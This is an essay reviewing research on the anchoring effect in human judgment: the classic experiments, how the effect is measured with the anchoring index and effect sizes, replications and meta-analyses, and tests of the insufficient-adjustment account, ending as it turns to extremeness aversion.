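# Anchoring in judgment: how a first number or idea limits what people consider, and how others exploit it

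## What an anchor is and how its pull is measured

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or idea, called the anchor, on the judgments that follow. The anchoring effect is the difference between the judgments people make after encountering different anchors. Psychologists have found it in guesses about general knowledge, price estimates, legal judgments and negotiations. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, ranks it among the easiest findings in psychology to replicate.

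### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent in the group whose wheel stopped at 65.

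Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* adds a detail that the article leaves out. According to LitCharts' study guide to the book, he and Tversky had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. The experiment is still sound, since the number had nothing to do with the United Nations. The wheel's effect is also clear without knowing the true percentage, because the two groups should have given much the same answers if the wheel had no influence.

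In a second task in the same article, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 and the other saw the same numbers in descending order, starting from 8. Nobody can finish the calculation in five seconds, so people multiply the first few terms and extrapolate. After four terms, the ascending group has reached 24 and the descending group 1,680. The median estimates were 512 for the ascending group and 2,250 for the descending group, both far below the true answer of 40,320. Instead of getting an anchor from a wheel, the students made their own from an unfinished calculation.

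Tversky and Kahneman took both results as signs of a heuristic, a simple mental operation that replaces a difficult one. They compared it to judging distance by how sharp an object looks. This rule mostly works, because distant things do look blurrier, but it leads people to overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on very clear days. A bias, in this usage, is an error that the rule itself causes in a predictable direction, whereas careless mistakes would fall on either side of the truth. Tversky and Kahneman did not think wishful thinking or lack of effort explained these errors well, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect. They called the heuristic behind that effect adjustment from an anchor, though psychologists still dispute whether people really adjust.

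Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, point out that researchers use "anchoring" for a procedure (showing people a number before they judge), for a result (judgments that end up too close to the number) and for the mental process that is supposed to connect them. An experiment can show that the result occurs without showing what process produces it.

### Two questions, one after the other

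Most later experiments follow the design of the wheel study but don't use a wheel. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a version that works with a class of twenty. A separate group first answers some hard general-knowledge questions without seeing any anchors. The experimenter then sets a high and a low anchor for each question, one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) above and below the group's mean. The experimenter tells the actual participants that they are helping to test the wording of a quiz and that a random device picked the numbers in it.

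Participants next answer a comparative question, such as whether the average winter temperature in Antarctica is higher or lower than −17°C, and then give their own estimate of the temperature. Each person sees high anchors on two questions and low anchors on two others. A second version of the questionnaire swaps the high and low anchors, so that an unusually hard question cannot be mistaken for an effect of the anchor.

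The comparative question makes sure that people attend to the number and compare it with the thing they are judging. Chapman and Johnson note that some experimenters leave this question out. A number that is merely present, like a page number in the corner of a form, is an incidental anchor, and findings about numbers that people were asked to compare may not apply to it. In the 1974 study, Tversky and Kahneman told people to move up or down from the number. Later studies ask people for their best estimate instead, which is a fairer test because it does not instruct them to adjust.

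### The anchoring index

A difference of 20 points on a percentage scale is hard to compare with a difference of 1,200 miles in estimates of a river's length. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a common measure in a study of 156 Berkeley students and 15 uncertain quantities. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that re-creates classic experiments with simulated participants, describes the design. A calibration group of 53 students estimated all 15 quantities without any anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors. The other 103 students answered the comparative question, gave an estimate and rated their confidence in it on a ten-point scale.

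Choosing anchors this way keeps them within the range of what some students would have said unprompted. It also makes a low anchor about equally low for every question, whether the quantity is in miles or in people. The index itself, as Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, reproduce it, is a single division:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

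An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean index of 0.49 across the 15 quantities.

A calibration group also makes it possible to measure each anchor's pull separately, as one of their questions, on the length of the Mississippi, shows. The anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, and the median estimates were 300 and 1,500, which gives an index of 0.62. Students who saw no anchor had a median of 800. The low anchor therefore moved the median 500 miles of a possible 730 (0.68), and the high anchor moved it 700 of a possible 1,200 (0.58). The 1974 article gives no median for people who never saw a wheel, so we can't tell whether 10 or 65 had the stronger pull.

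A similar index can be calculated from more recent data. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes a variant of the United Nations question that asks for the number of African countries, and another question about the tallest redwood tree. It reports means, whereas Jacowitz and Kahneman used medians, so its two rows below only approximate their index.

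| Question | Low and high anchor | Estimates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African share of the UN (per cent) | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 | 0.36 |
| Length of the Mississippi (miles) | 70 and 2,000 | 300 and 1,500 | 0.62 |
| African countries in the UN (number) | 12 and 65 | 26 and 48 | 0.41 |
| Tallest redwood (feet) | 85 and 1,000 | 165 and 839 | 0.74 |

The index divides by the distance between the anchors, so it tends to fall when an experimenter picks absurdly distant ones, even if people's answers keep moving. Chapman and Johnson describe this pattern in their own experiment, in which people set selling prices for lotteries after seeing anchors of up to 28 times the lottery's expected value. The anchors still worked, but the most extreme ones had a smaller proportional effect. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of how easily people are swayed about trees and rivers.

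### When moving towards an anchor is a mistake

The Mississippi is about 2,300 miles long, so the students given the high anchor came closer to the truth than those given no anchor. An anchoring effect is a difference between groups, and it does not show that each person would have done better by ignoring the number.

Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone valuing an inherited antique chair. The person remembers the price of a very similar chair, in slightly better condition, at a local dealer, and can reasonably start from that price and subtract a little. It would be a mistake to start from the price of a less similar chair, signed by its designer, and subtract too little for the missing signature. The quality of an estimate depends on how relevant the starting number is and whether the judge gives it the right weight.

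Suppose a person has a private guess, then sees a number, and treats each as an imperfect measurement of the truth. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate is (1 − w) × guess + w × number, where w is the variance of the guess's error divided by the sum of the two variances. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) People should therefore move further toward the number when they know less or when the number is more reliable. A number from a wheel isn't a measurement of the truth, so w should be 0. If everyone followed the rule with the same w, two groups with different anchors would differ by w times the gap between the anchors, and the anchoring index would equal w. The correct index for a random anchor is therefore 0, and anything above that is error. For an informative anchor the correct index is above 0, but usually nobody knows by how much.

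This problem limits what we can conclude from Yasseri and Reher's experiment, which has the advantage of having taken place outside the laboratory. They used a mobile game whose players predict real events. One question asked how long a particular flight from Toronto to Paris would take, and players could unlock a hint. Some then saw the longest duration of the previous ten days (6 hours 51 minutes) and others the shortest (6 hours 23 minutes). Both hints were true. The mean index across the questions was 0.61, higher than Jacowitz and Kahneman's 0.49, and Yasseri and Reher attribute this partly to the hints' relevance. But a relevant hint should change people's estimates. They reply that the hint was often no more useful than one every player had already seen. That is a reasonable argument that players gave it too much weight, but it doesn't establish how much weight would have been right.

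People also generally assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and would not mention a number for no reason, an idea psychologists take from the philosopher Paul Grice. If a stranger asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, people naturally suppose that its length is somewhere near that. A participant who reasons this way about an experimenter's number is following a normal rule of conversation that the experimenter has broken. Answers to the redwood question may reflect this reasoning, because nothing in its wording warned people that 1,000 feet was arbitrary.

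This is why experimenters use wheels and dice, and tell participants that chance chose the number. Chapman and Johnson mention a clear example in which participants estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat after considering a figure built from their own phone numbers. In two of their own experiments, they also asked people whether a randomly generated anchor was informative. Some said it was, and the relation between that belief and the size of the effect went in opposite directions in the two experiments. In both, the estimates of people who called the anchor uninformative still moved towards it. Politeness to the experimenter probably adds to many anchoring results, but it cannot fully explain these.

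### Numbers and ideas

So far every anchor has been a number. *What have I just done?*, a journal article on how anchors affect people's reports of their own recent behaviour, defines anchors as relevant or irrelevant numbers that influence judgments. Chapman and Johnson limit the term to uninformative numbers. Many people use the word more loosely, to include ideas. If a doctor reads "probably flu" in a referral letter, or a customer tells a mechanic that it must be the battery, colleagues may later say that the first diagnosis anchored the doctor or mechanic.

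The two cases may be related, but the anchoring index only works for numbers. It measures how far an anchor shifts an estimate along a scale, and no scale runs from a flat battery to a broken starter motor. A suggested explanation might instead crowd out the others, so that the mechanic never thinks of the starter motor. This would affect hypothesis generation, which is bringing possible answers to mind, as distinct from weighing the ones already on the list. Measuring it takes different experiments, which count the explanations people come up with or check whether the right one is among them.

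It is also harder to prove that people are wrong to be influenced by a first idea than by a first number. A wheel of fortune can produce an arbitrary number, but explanations mostly come from someone who had a reason to offer them, and taking that reason seriously is often sensible. Results from experiments with arbitrary numbers, however many there are, don't by themselves show that a first idea limits what people consider.

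### Effect size, preregistration and replication

An effect size measures how large a difference is in units that allow comparison between studies. The most common, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' means by the standard deviation within the groups. If the means differ by 20 points and the standard deviation is 25, d is 0.8. If people agree more closely and the standard deviation is only 10, the same 20 points give a d of 2. Because d depends on this spread and the anchoring index does not, one study can have a larger d than another even though its anchors moved people less. Some researchers report a correlation instead, which runs from −1 to 1. Statistical significance, by contrast, depends only on how often chance would produce a difference at least as big as the one observed if there were no real effect, and with enough participants even a trivial difference will be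 significant.

Researchers preregister a study by putting their hypothesis, sample size and analysis on record before collecting the data. Otherwise, they can try several analyses and publish the one that came out best, perhaps without noticing. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports preregistered experiments, which is one reason to take its results more seriously than those of older studies with a few dozen students.

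A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants. The Many Labs project retested 13 psychological effects on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, and 10 of the effects held up consistently (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). The result of a single replication can be harder to judge. Maniadis, Tufano and List tried to repeat a well-known anchoring experiment on prices and declared a failure to replicate. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) found the new results entirely consistent with the original ones.

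## How large the effect is and where it fails to appear

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis published in *Management Science* in 2026, pools 2,601 effect sizes from experiments with numeric anchors. Of these, 1,280 compare a high-anchor group with a low-anchor group. The average is a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for a slight upward bias in small samples.

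Suppose the answers of a high-anchor group and a low-anchor group are both bell-shaped and equally spread out, and their averages differ by 0.825 standard deviations. The average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than about 80 per cent of the low-anchor group. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the high anchor gives the higher answer about 72 times in 100, compared with 50 if anchors had no effect. The two sets of answers still overlap by about two thirds, so the effect is hard to spot in any one person, though it is obvious in the group averages.

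The confidence interval is narrow because there are so many results, and it describes only the average. Schley and Weingarten also report an I² of 93.73 per cent, an estimate of how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. With a share that high, the average of 0.825 is a poor guess at what the next experiment will find. Large replications have produced effects from 0.04 to 2.42, depending on the question and the kind of anchor.

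Publication bias could also distort the average. Journals prefer significant results, and a small study can only get one by finding a large effect. With 20 people in each group, d must reach about 0.64 to be significant, but with 500 in each group 0.12 is enough. If small studies that found little go unpublished, the published ones exaggerate the effect. Statisticians therefore check whether smaller studies report larger effects, and estimate what the average would be without that pattern. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect was still large after they corrected for it. In *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the work, the corrections lowered the average only slightly. Corrections are still guesses about unseen results, so repeating the experiments on a large scale is a safer test.

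### Repeating the classic questions

The Many Labs project tested anchoring with four of the 15 questions that Jacowitz and Kahneman had used in 1995. According to *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, each question received between about 5,300 and 5,600 usable answers from the project's 36 samples, 25 of them in the United States. All four questions produced a significant anchoring effect in every sample, a result the project found for none of its other effects.

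| Question | Low and high anchor | Mean estimates | Index | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

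The mean estimates come from *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author assembled them from the project's raw data. The d values are all larger than the 0.93 that the project's team calculated for the original study, as if anchoring had grown stronger since 1995. But the gap between the groups was smaller in the replication for all four questions. In 1995 the median estimates for babies were 1,000 and 40,000, which gives an index of 0.78, compared with 0.47 in the replication. (The comparison is rough, because the replication figures are means.)

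There are several possible reasons for the mismatch. The team derived the 0.93 from a correlation averaged over all 15 questions in a study with a different design, so it isn't strictly comparable. Many Labs also told people that Everest was higher than 2,000 feet instead of asking whether it was higher or lower. That rules out some of the wilder answers and may have brought people's answers closer together, which raises d. The post doesn't establish which explanation is right, but either way a d of 2.42 doesn't mean that people simply adopted the anchor as their answer.

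The size of the effect varied between samples even though every site ran the same procedure on a computer. I² ranged from 40 per cent for the babies question to 91 per cent for the Chicago question. The team suggests that samples differed in how much they knew about Everest, New York or Chicago. Taking part online or in a laboratory, or in the United States or elsewhere, made little difference. The LessWrong post similarly points out that most people have no idea how many babies are born each day, but some know roughly how far New York is from San Francisco, and that distance has the lowest index in the table. A sensible judge who knows less should give more weight to an outside number, so part of this pattern would appear even if nobody were biased.

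### What makes it shrink or grow

Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, for incidental anchors and for anchors from a different dimension, such as a weight that people see before they estimate a length. Random numbers have less influence than numbers that might mean something. The effect also shrinks when experimenters pay people for accuracy, use a technique meant to reduce anchoring, or tell them whether the true value is above or below the anchor.

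These comparisons are between studies, and studies that differ in one way usually differ in others. Economists commonly pay their participants, and they often ask about prices. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021), a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found only a moderate overall effect. If paid experiments show smaller effects, the cause could be the money, the prices, or some other practice common among researchers who pay. Publication bias may also be worse for some kinds of study than for others.

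A metastudy varies many features of a design within one experiment and randomly assigns participants to the different versions. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered metastudy with 1,968 participants that tested moderators, the factors that make an effect larger or smaller. More extreme anchors increased the effect, as did cognitive load (occupying people's attention with something else while they judge). Debiasing reduced it, as did less diagnostic anchors, which carry less information about the answer. People who thought they knew more about the subject showed smaller effects. Payment, directional information, the precision of the anchor (5,012 rather than 5,000) and a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference.

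The result for extreme anchors doesn't contradict Chapman and Johnson's, since d can rise while the anchoring index falls.

The metastudy and the meta-analysis agree about anchors from another dimension, extremity, load, knowledge and debiasing. They disagree about payment and directional information, which the meta-analysis links to smaller effects. The metastudy has the better design for testing payment, and its result matches Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 report that paying for accuracy did not help. But it can't rule out a modest influence. Splitting its 1,968 participants by anchor and payment leaves about 490 in each of four groups. If each person answered one question, the estimated influence of payment on d would have a margin of error of about ±0.18. Several questions per person would narrow that. The payment might also have been too small to matter, whereas the studies pooled in the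 meta-analysis covered many amounts.

The evidence on cognitive load is less settled than the metastudy alone suggests. In three replications with 657 people in total, Röseler (2024) found robust anchoring effects but no sign that load, a warning about anchoring, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking changed them. Three small studies can easily miss an influence that a larger one detects, but load is not a dependable way to strengthen anchoring.

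The metastudy's results fit insufficient adjustment better than selective accessibility, and they also fit an account based on noise, the imprecision of people's judgments. Lee and Morewedge's *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (2022) reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, in which anchors had larger effects when the quantity being judged, such as the number of dots in a picture, was larger. They argue that people perceive large quantities less precisely, so a wider range of answers seems plausible and an anchor can shift their judgments further. This would also explain some of the variation in the literature, because two experiments with equally biased participants can produce different effects if the question in one is vaguer.

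### Numbers in the background

Claims about incidental anchors, which are numbers people happen to see, have held up much worse than the classic two-question experiment. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich reported that people who saw a photograph of a football player thought he was more likely to make a sack (a tackle on the opposing quarterback) if he wore number 94 than if he wore 54. People also said they would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. If these findings were right, numbers we happen to see would interfere with almost all our judgments.

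Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated another test from the same research, in which people estimated a product's sales. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists the effect as d = 0.04 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.09), compared with 0.30 in the original. Shanks and colleagues' *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (2020) reports three further studies that found no significant effect of incidental anchors on price estimates. The standard procedure, with its comparative question, produced robust effects, so the participants were not unusually hard to anchor. Shanks and colleagues conclude that people have to think explicitly about a number before it can anchor them. Consistent with this, Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021) found in five experiments with 493 people that a number shown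 on its own had no effect.

The older positive results for incidental anchoring probably owe a lot to selective publication. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a reanalysis on the research-credibility blog Replication Index, notes that 73 per cent of the published tests were significant. From the pattern of results, it estimates that only about 6 per cent of such tests would be significant if researchers reported all of them, when chance alone would produce 5 per cent. After correction, the average effect was close to zero. An earlier meta-analysis of nearly the same studies found a d of 0.40 even after correcting for bias, ten times what a large replication found. The blog argues that the meta-analysis may have coded the wrong tests. Since a corrected average can differ this much from a replication, the main reason to trust the classic anchoring effect is that Many Labs reproduced it.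 A secondary reason is that its estimate of 0.825 stayed large after correction.

A stronger result comes from sales data for 1,477 classic cars sold at auction, where the price of one car was related to the price of the next, with an effect of about 0.2. But bidders had just watched the previous sale, and the price of one classic car is somewhat relevant to the price of another, unlike the number on a football shirt.

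Demonstrations can still be persuasive. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalls a forecasting workshop for about a dozen people. Half got question sheets with a large number in the corner, where a page number would go, and half got sheets with a small one. The two groups' average forecasts differed about tenfold, but with roughly six people in each group, one or two very high forecasts could produce a gap like that.

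The evidence for subliminal anchors, which appear too briefly for people to notice, is also weak. Mussweiler and Englich (2005) had people concentrate on a screen for a minute while a number, hidden among symbols, flashed ten times for 33 milliseconds each. They reported that the numbers changed estimates of the average temperature in Germany and the price of a mid-range car, with an effect size of 0.69 across 76 people. A year later, another team reported that subliminal anchors worked only under time pressure, whereas Mussweiler and Englich had told people to take their time.

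*Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered replications of both experiments. For the car question, 165 people were flashed either €10,000 or €40,000. The group shown €40,000 gave a lower average estimate (about €19,400) than the group shown €10,000 (about €24,400), but the difference was not significant. Participants could pick out the flashed number slightly more often than chance, so for some it was not subliminal. The number had no visible effect on those participants either, although people who sense a manipulation might shift their estimates away from the number. The replication of the time-pressure experiment cut the exposure to 17 milliseconds and also found no effect.

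### Who is easily anchored

Psychologists have often asked whether anchoring depends on personality or intelligence. To answer, they need a reliable score for each person's susceptibility, which means that someone who sticks close to the anchor on one question should tend to do so on others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested the reliability of four such scores in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, using data from 41 studies and 9,825 people. One score divides the distance from the anchor to the person's estimate by the distance from the anchor to the truth, so a low score means the anchor had a strong pull. If the truth is 5 and the anchor is 6, an estimate of 5.1 scores 0.9 and an estimate of 5.6 scores 0.4.

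Across all the scores, the average correlation between two questions was 0.126. Researchers usually want at least 0.3. Asking more questions improves reliability because random fluctuations cancel out. With k questions and an average correlation r, the standard formula for reliability is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). The median study asked six questions, which gives a reliability of about 0.46. Reaching the usual minimum of 0.7 would take about 17 questions.

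An unreliable measure hides real relationships as well as producing unstable ones. Suppose susceptibility truly correlates at 0.3 with some trait, and the test for that trait has a reliability of 0.8. If the anchoring score has a reliability of 0.46, the expected observed correlation is only about 0.18. A study with 151 people, the median in this data set, would miss it about four times in ten, and any significant correlation it did find would tend to be too high. This may explain why findings on personality and anchoring so often contradict each other. According to Röseler and colleagues, later meta-analyses and replications put the average relationship at about zero for cognitive ability, self-control and the Big Five personality traits.

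Some studies did produce reliable scores, but most of those had another problem. If all the anchors in a test are high, a person who tends to guess high will seem strongly anchored on every question, so the score will be consistent but will measure that tendency instead. One apparent exception is a task in which people make an estimate, receive advice, and then revise. How far a person moves towards the advice is reasonably stable from question to question. But their own estimate and the adviser's can both act as anchors, so a small movement could mean either resistance to the advice or attachment to the first guess.

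Low reliability is compatible with a large effect and may even result from one, because if an anchor pulls nearly everyone by a similar amount, people differ too little for a test to rank them. Susceptibility might also change from moment to moment or depend on the topic. Dependence on the topic would fit the metastudy's finding about knowledge, since someone who knows a lot about rivers may know nothing about redwoods. The data included no estimates by experts, so they don't show whether professionals differ reliably from one another in their own field. For the general public, an employer or court has no sound basis for using a short anchoring test to pick out people who resist anchors, and doing well on one question is not a good reason to expect to resist the anchor in the next.

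## Adjusting from a starting value and stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. Psychologists call this account insufficient adjustment. The 1974 experiments provided no direct evidence that people adjust, however. If people do adjust, paying them for accuracy should make them keep adjusting for longer. After repeated studies found that payment made no difference, many researchers concluded that people don't adjust at all.

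### Starting from a number known to be wrong

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich revived the account with questions that lead people to supply their own starting value. When asked at what temperature vodka freezes, many Americans think of 32°F, the freezing point of water. They know that vodka freezes at a lower temperature, so 32 is wrong but useful as a starting point. Epley and Gilovich call this a self-generated anchor, while a number on a wheel is a provided anchor. They also asked when George Washington was elected president (people think of 1776), how long an elephant's pregnancy lasts (nine months) and at what temperature water boils on Mount Everest (212°F).

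To describe what happens next, they borrowed the test-operate-test-exit (TOTE) loop, which psychologists had devised for human behaviour in general. People first test the starting value by asking whether it could be the answer. If it couldn't, they operate on it by adding or subtracting, then test the new value. They repeat this until a value passes the test, then exit and give that value as their estimate.

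Suppose someone thinks vodka could freeze anywhere between −30°F and 0°F, and adjusts in steps of 10 degrees. Starting from 32°F, this person rejects 22, 12 and 2, then accepts −8. The middle of the believable range is −15, so the answer is too warm by the person's own beliefs. Someone with the same beliefs who started from −60 and worked upwards would stop at −30. Their answers differ by 22 degrees because each stopped at the first believable value. Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) gives this as the reason adjustments fall short, and predicts that estimates will lie in the half of the believable range nearer the anchor. They did when people generated the anchor themselves, but not when it was provided.

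Epley and Gilovich had other evidence that the two kinds of anchor work differently. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), people described how they had reached their answers, and they mentioned adjusting only when the anchor was self-generated. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) summarises further results. People moved further from their own anchors if they shook their heads while answering rather than nodded, if they enjoyed effortful thinking, or if they were offered money for accuracy. They moved less far if they had been drinking. None of these factors made a difference with provided anchors. Epley and Gilovich excluded participants who didn't know the relevant starting value, about 21 per cent of them in one 2001 experiment.

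Much of this evidence has since weakened. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page in FORRT's replication atlas, lists one failed and one mixed replication of the 2006 article. The mixed one is Röseler, Bögler and colleagues' *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (2024), the set of three replications described in the previous section. None of the influences it tested changed the effect of either kind of anchor, so the part that failed to replicate was the evidence about the process behind anchoring.

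### Knowing which way to go

The effect of payment on self-generated anchors has held up better. Simmons and colleagues reproduced it, but they think it depends on whether people know which way to adjust, not on where the anchor comes from. People who start from 32°F know they have to adjust downward, but people asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles often don't know which way to adjust, and when they try harder they may decide they have already gone too far.

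Their example is the number of hairs on a buffalo. Someone given the number 500,000 might guess that the truth is a bit higher and say 520,000. If you offered them money to get closer, 540,000 would seem no better than 500,000, because the original step up was a guess. More effort could therefore move the estimate in either direction, and across a group the movements would roughly cancel out. An experimenter who looked only at the average would see no effect of payment, even if everybody had adjusted carefully.

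Simmons and colleagues first checked whether people have these doubts. They asked 179 students for the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, with 1,200 miles as the anchor, and then asked whether their estimates were more likely to be too high or too low. Only 27 per cent thought they had moved too little from the anchor. Among those told beforehand which side of the anchor the truth lay on, 51 per cent thought they had.

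In the main experiment, 249 students answered ten questions with provided anchors. Half were told whether each answer was above or below the anchor, and half could win $100 for being the most accurate. The prize moved estimates further from the anchors only when people knew the direction, and it then reduced the anchoring effect on all ten questions. Knowing the direction also cut the average anchoring index from 0.51 to 0.32, though this could happen without any adjustment. People who know that a river is longer than the low anchor can rule out answers below it, and people who know that it is shorter than the high anchor can rule out answers above it. That alone brings the two groups' estimates closer together.

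Another experiment tested a self-generated anchor when people didn't know which way to adjust. Some people estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others estimated the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups mostly started from 98.6°F, but only the first knew that the answer had to be higher. When they could revise their estimates for a prize, the people estimating the human record moved further from 98.6, by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, while those estimating the bobcat's temperature moved back towards it by 0.21.

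Simmons and colleagues also asked 105 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how certain they were about the direction of adjustment for questions that Epley and Gilovich had used. The table gives some of these questions.

| Question | Anchor | Source of anchor | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing point of vodka | 32°F | Self-generated | 5.71 |
| Length of an elephant's pregnancy | 9 months | Self-generated | 5.49 |
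| Boiling point of water on Everest | 212°F | Self-generated | 5.24 |
| Washington's election | 1776 | Self-generated | 5.20 |
| Length of the Mississippi | 2,000 miles | Provided | 3.88 |
| Average length of a whale | 69 feet | Provided | 4.12 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | Provided | 6.11 |

Across all the questions, people's certainty about which direction to adjust averaged 5.60 for self-generated anchors and 4.56 for provided ones. The Chicago question is an exception that supports the argument. Its provided anchor, 200,000, is so obviously too low that people were surer of the direction than they were on the vodka question. If Simmons and colleagues are right, payment should reduce anchoring on the Chicago question but not on the Mississippi question, although the experimenter provides both anchors.

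I find the argument more convincing than some of the statistics. The crucial result in the experiment with the $100 prize was barely significant, a later experiment had 57 participants, and none of the experiments was preregistered. The metastudy described in the previous section found that neither payment nor information about direction made much difference, and it's hard to see why direction would matter so much in 2010 but hardly at all in a larger test. Still, the argument shows that the old null results on payment were never good evidence against adjustment.

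### Adding a clock

If people adjust in steps, and steps take time, then people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formula so that they could test it. It has three quantities: the size of each step (strength), the time between steps (pause) and how many steps the person takes in all (number). After t seconds,

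adjustment = ⌊t ÷ pause⌋ × strength, while t is less than number × pause

adjustment = number × strength, from then on

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, because each step requires a full pause. If a person takes 3 steps of 4 units each, with a 2-second pause before each step, then after 3 seconds only one full pause has passed and the person has moved 4 units. After 6 seconds, the person has taken all three steps, moved 12 units and stopped.

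Suppose two groups get anchors of 0 and 40 when the truth is 20. If both have to answer after 3 seconds, they say 4 and 36, and the anchoring index is 0.8. With 6 seconds or more, they say 12 and 28, and the index is 0.4. A deadline that interrupts people halfway should therefore have a large effect, but a deadline of 10 seconds would have none. The formula doesn't give the length of a pause, so an experimenter has to try several deadlines and hope that one interrupts the process.

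The formula replaces the plausibility test with a fixed number of equal-sized steps. People's actual steps are probably not equal, since participants who reported each step in an earlier price-negotiation study took smaller steps as they went on. Neither simplification affects the prediction that less time means more anchoring.

Röseler and colleagues tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. They provided all the anchors and paid nobody for accuracy.

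In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was twice or half the true length. Some had two minutes for the whole list and the others had as long as they liked. The limit cut the median time from 266 to 124 seconds. Estimates made after high and low anchors differed by 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, and the gap between those two figures is well within what chance would produce.

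The fourth study used three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, about redwoods, members of the United Nations and the top speed of a house cat. The 368 participants in the analysis saw each anchor for five seconds. Some then had only seven seconds to answer, and took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for those without a limit. Anchoring was strong in both groups and no stronger with the time limit. The analysis left out 52 people who missed the deadline, and they may have been the people who adjust slowly, whom the deadline would have affected most.

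The other two studies are less useful. In one, 290 people marked the distance between two cities on a line, with between 4 and 22 seconds per question. The anchors had the opposite of their usual effect, as people overshot the truth instead of stopping short of it. People could also respond only in the last two seconds, however long they had waited, so all of them may have felt equally rushed. In the other study, 60 people chose between two answers for how many times the letter b appeared in a grid. The anchors had no detectable effect, so there was no anchoring for time pressure to strengthen.

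Across the four studies, the average correlation between time pressure and anchoring is 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the insufficient adjustment account is wrong. They would keep the idea that people adjust in steps but drop the assumption that they only move away from the anchor, a revision close to what Simmons and colleagues had proposed.

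A defender of Epley and Gilovich has two replies. The first is that their claim was about self-generated anchors, which none of the four studies used. Röseler and colleagues consider the distinction between self-generated and provided anchors obsolete, partly because of work by Simmons and colleagues, but someone who still accepts it would want the experiment repeated with a question that prompts a self-generated anchor, such as the freezing point of vodka. The second reply is that the steps might take only a fraction of a second, so that even the hurried participants had finished. This is possible, but it fits poorly with people's ability to describe their steps one by one. If the steps are too fast to interrupt, the account also loses its best prediction, that hurried people will stop closer to the anchor.

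The metastudy's finding that cognitive load increases anchoring seems to point the other way, but it is weaker support for early stopping than it looks. If people stop early because thinking takes effort, both a deadline and a distraction should make them stop earlier. But a distraction could also give people a vaguer sense of the right answer, so that the anchor moves their estimate further without changing the number of steps they take. Someone under a deadline may simply think faster. Some replications also found no effect of load.

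### Avoiding answers that feel extreme

People could also stay near an anchor without adjusting step by step, because a large departure from it feels excessive. Joshua Lewis, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons call this extremeness aversion. Simmons had defended adjustment in 2010. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports seven studies with 5,279 people.

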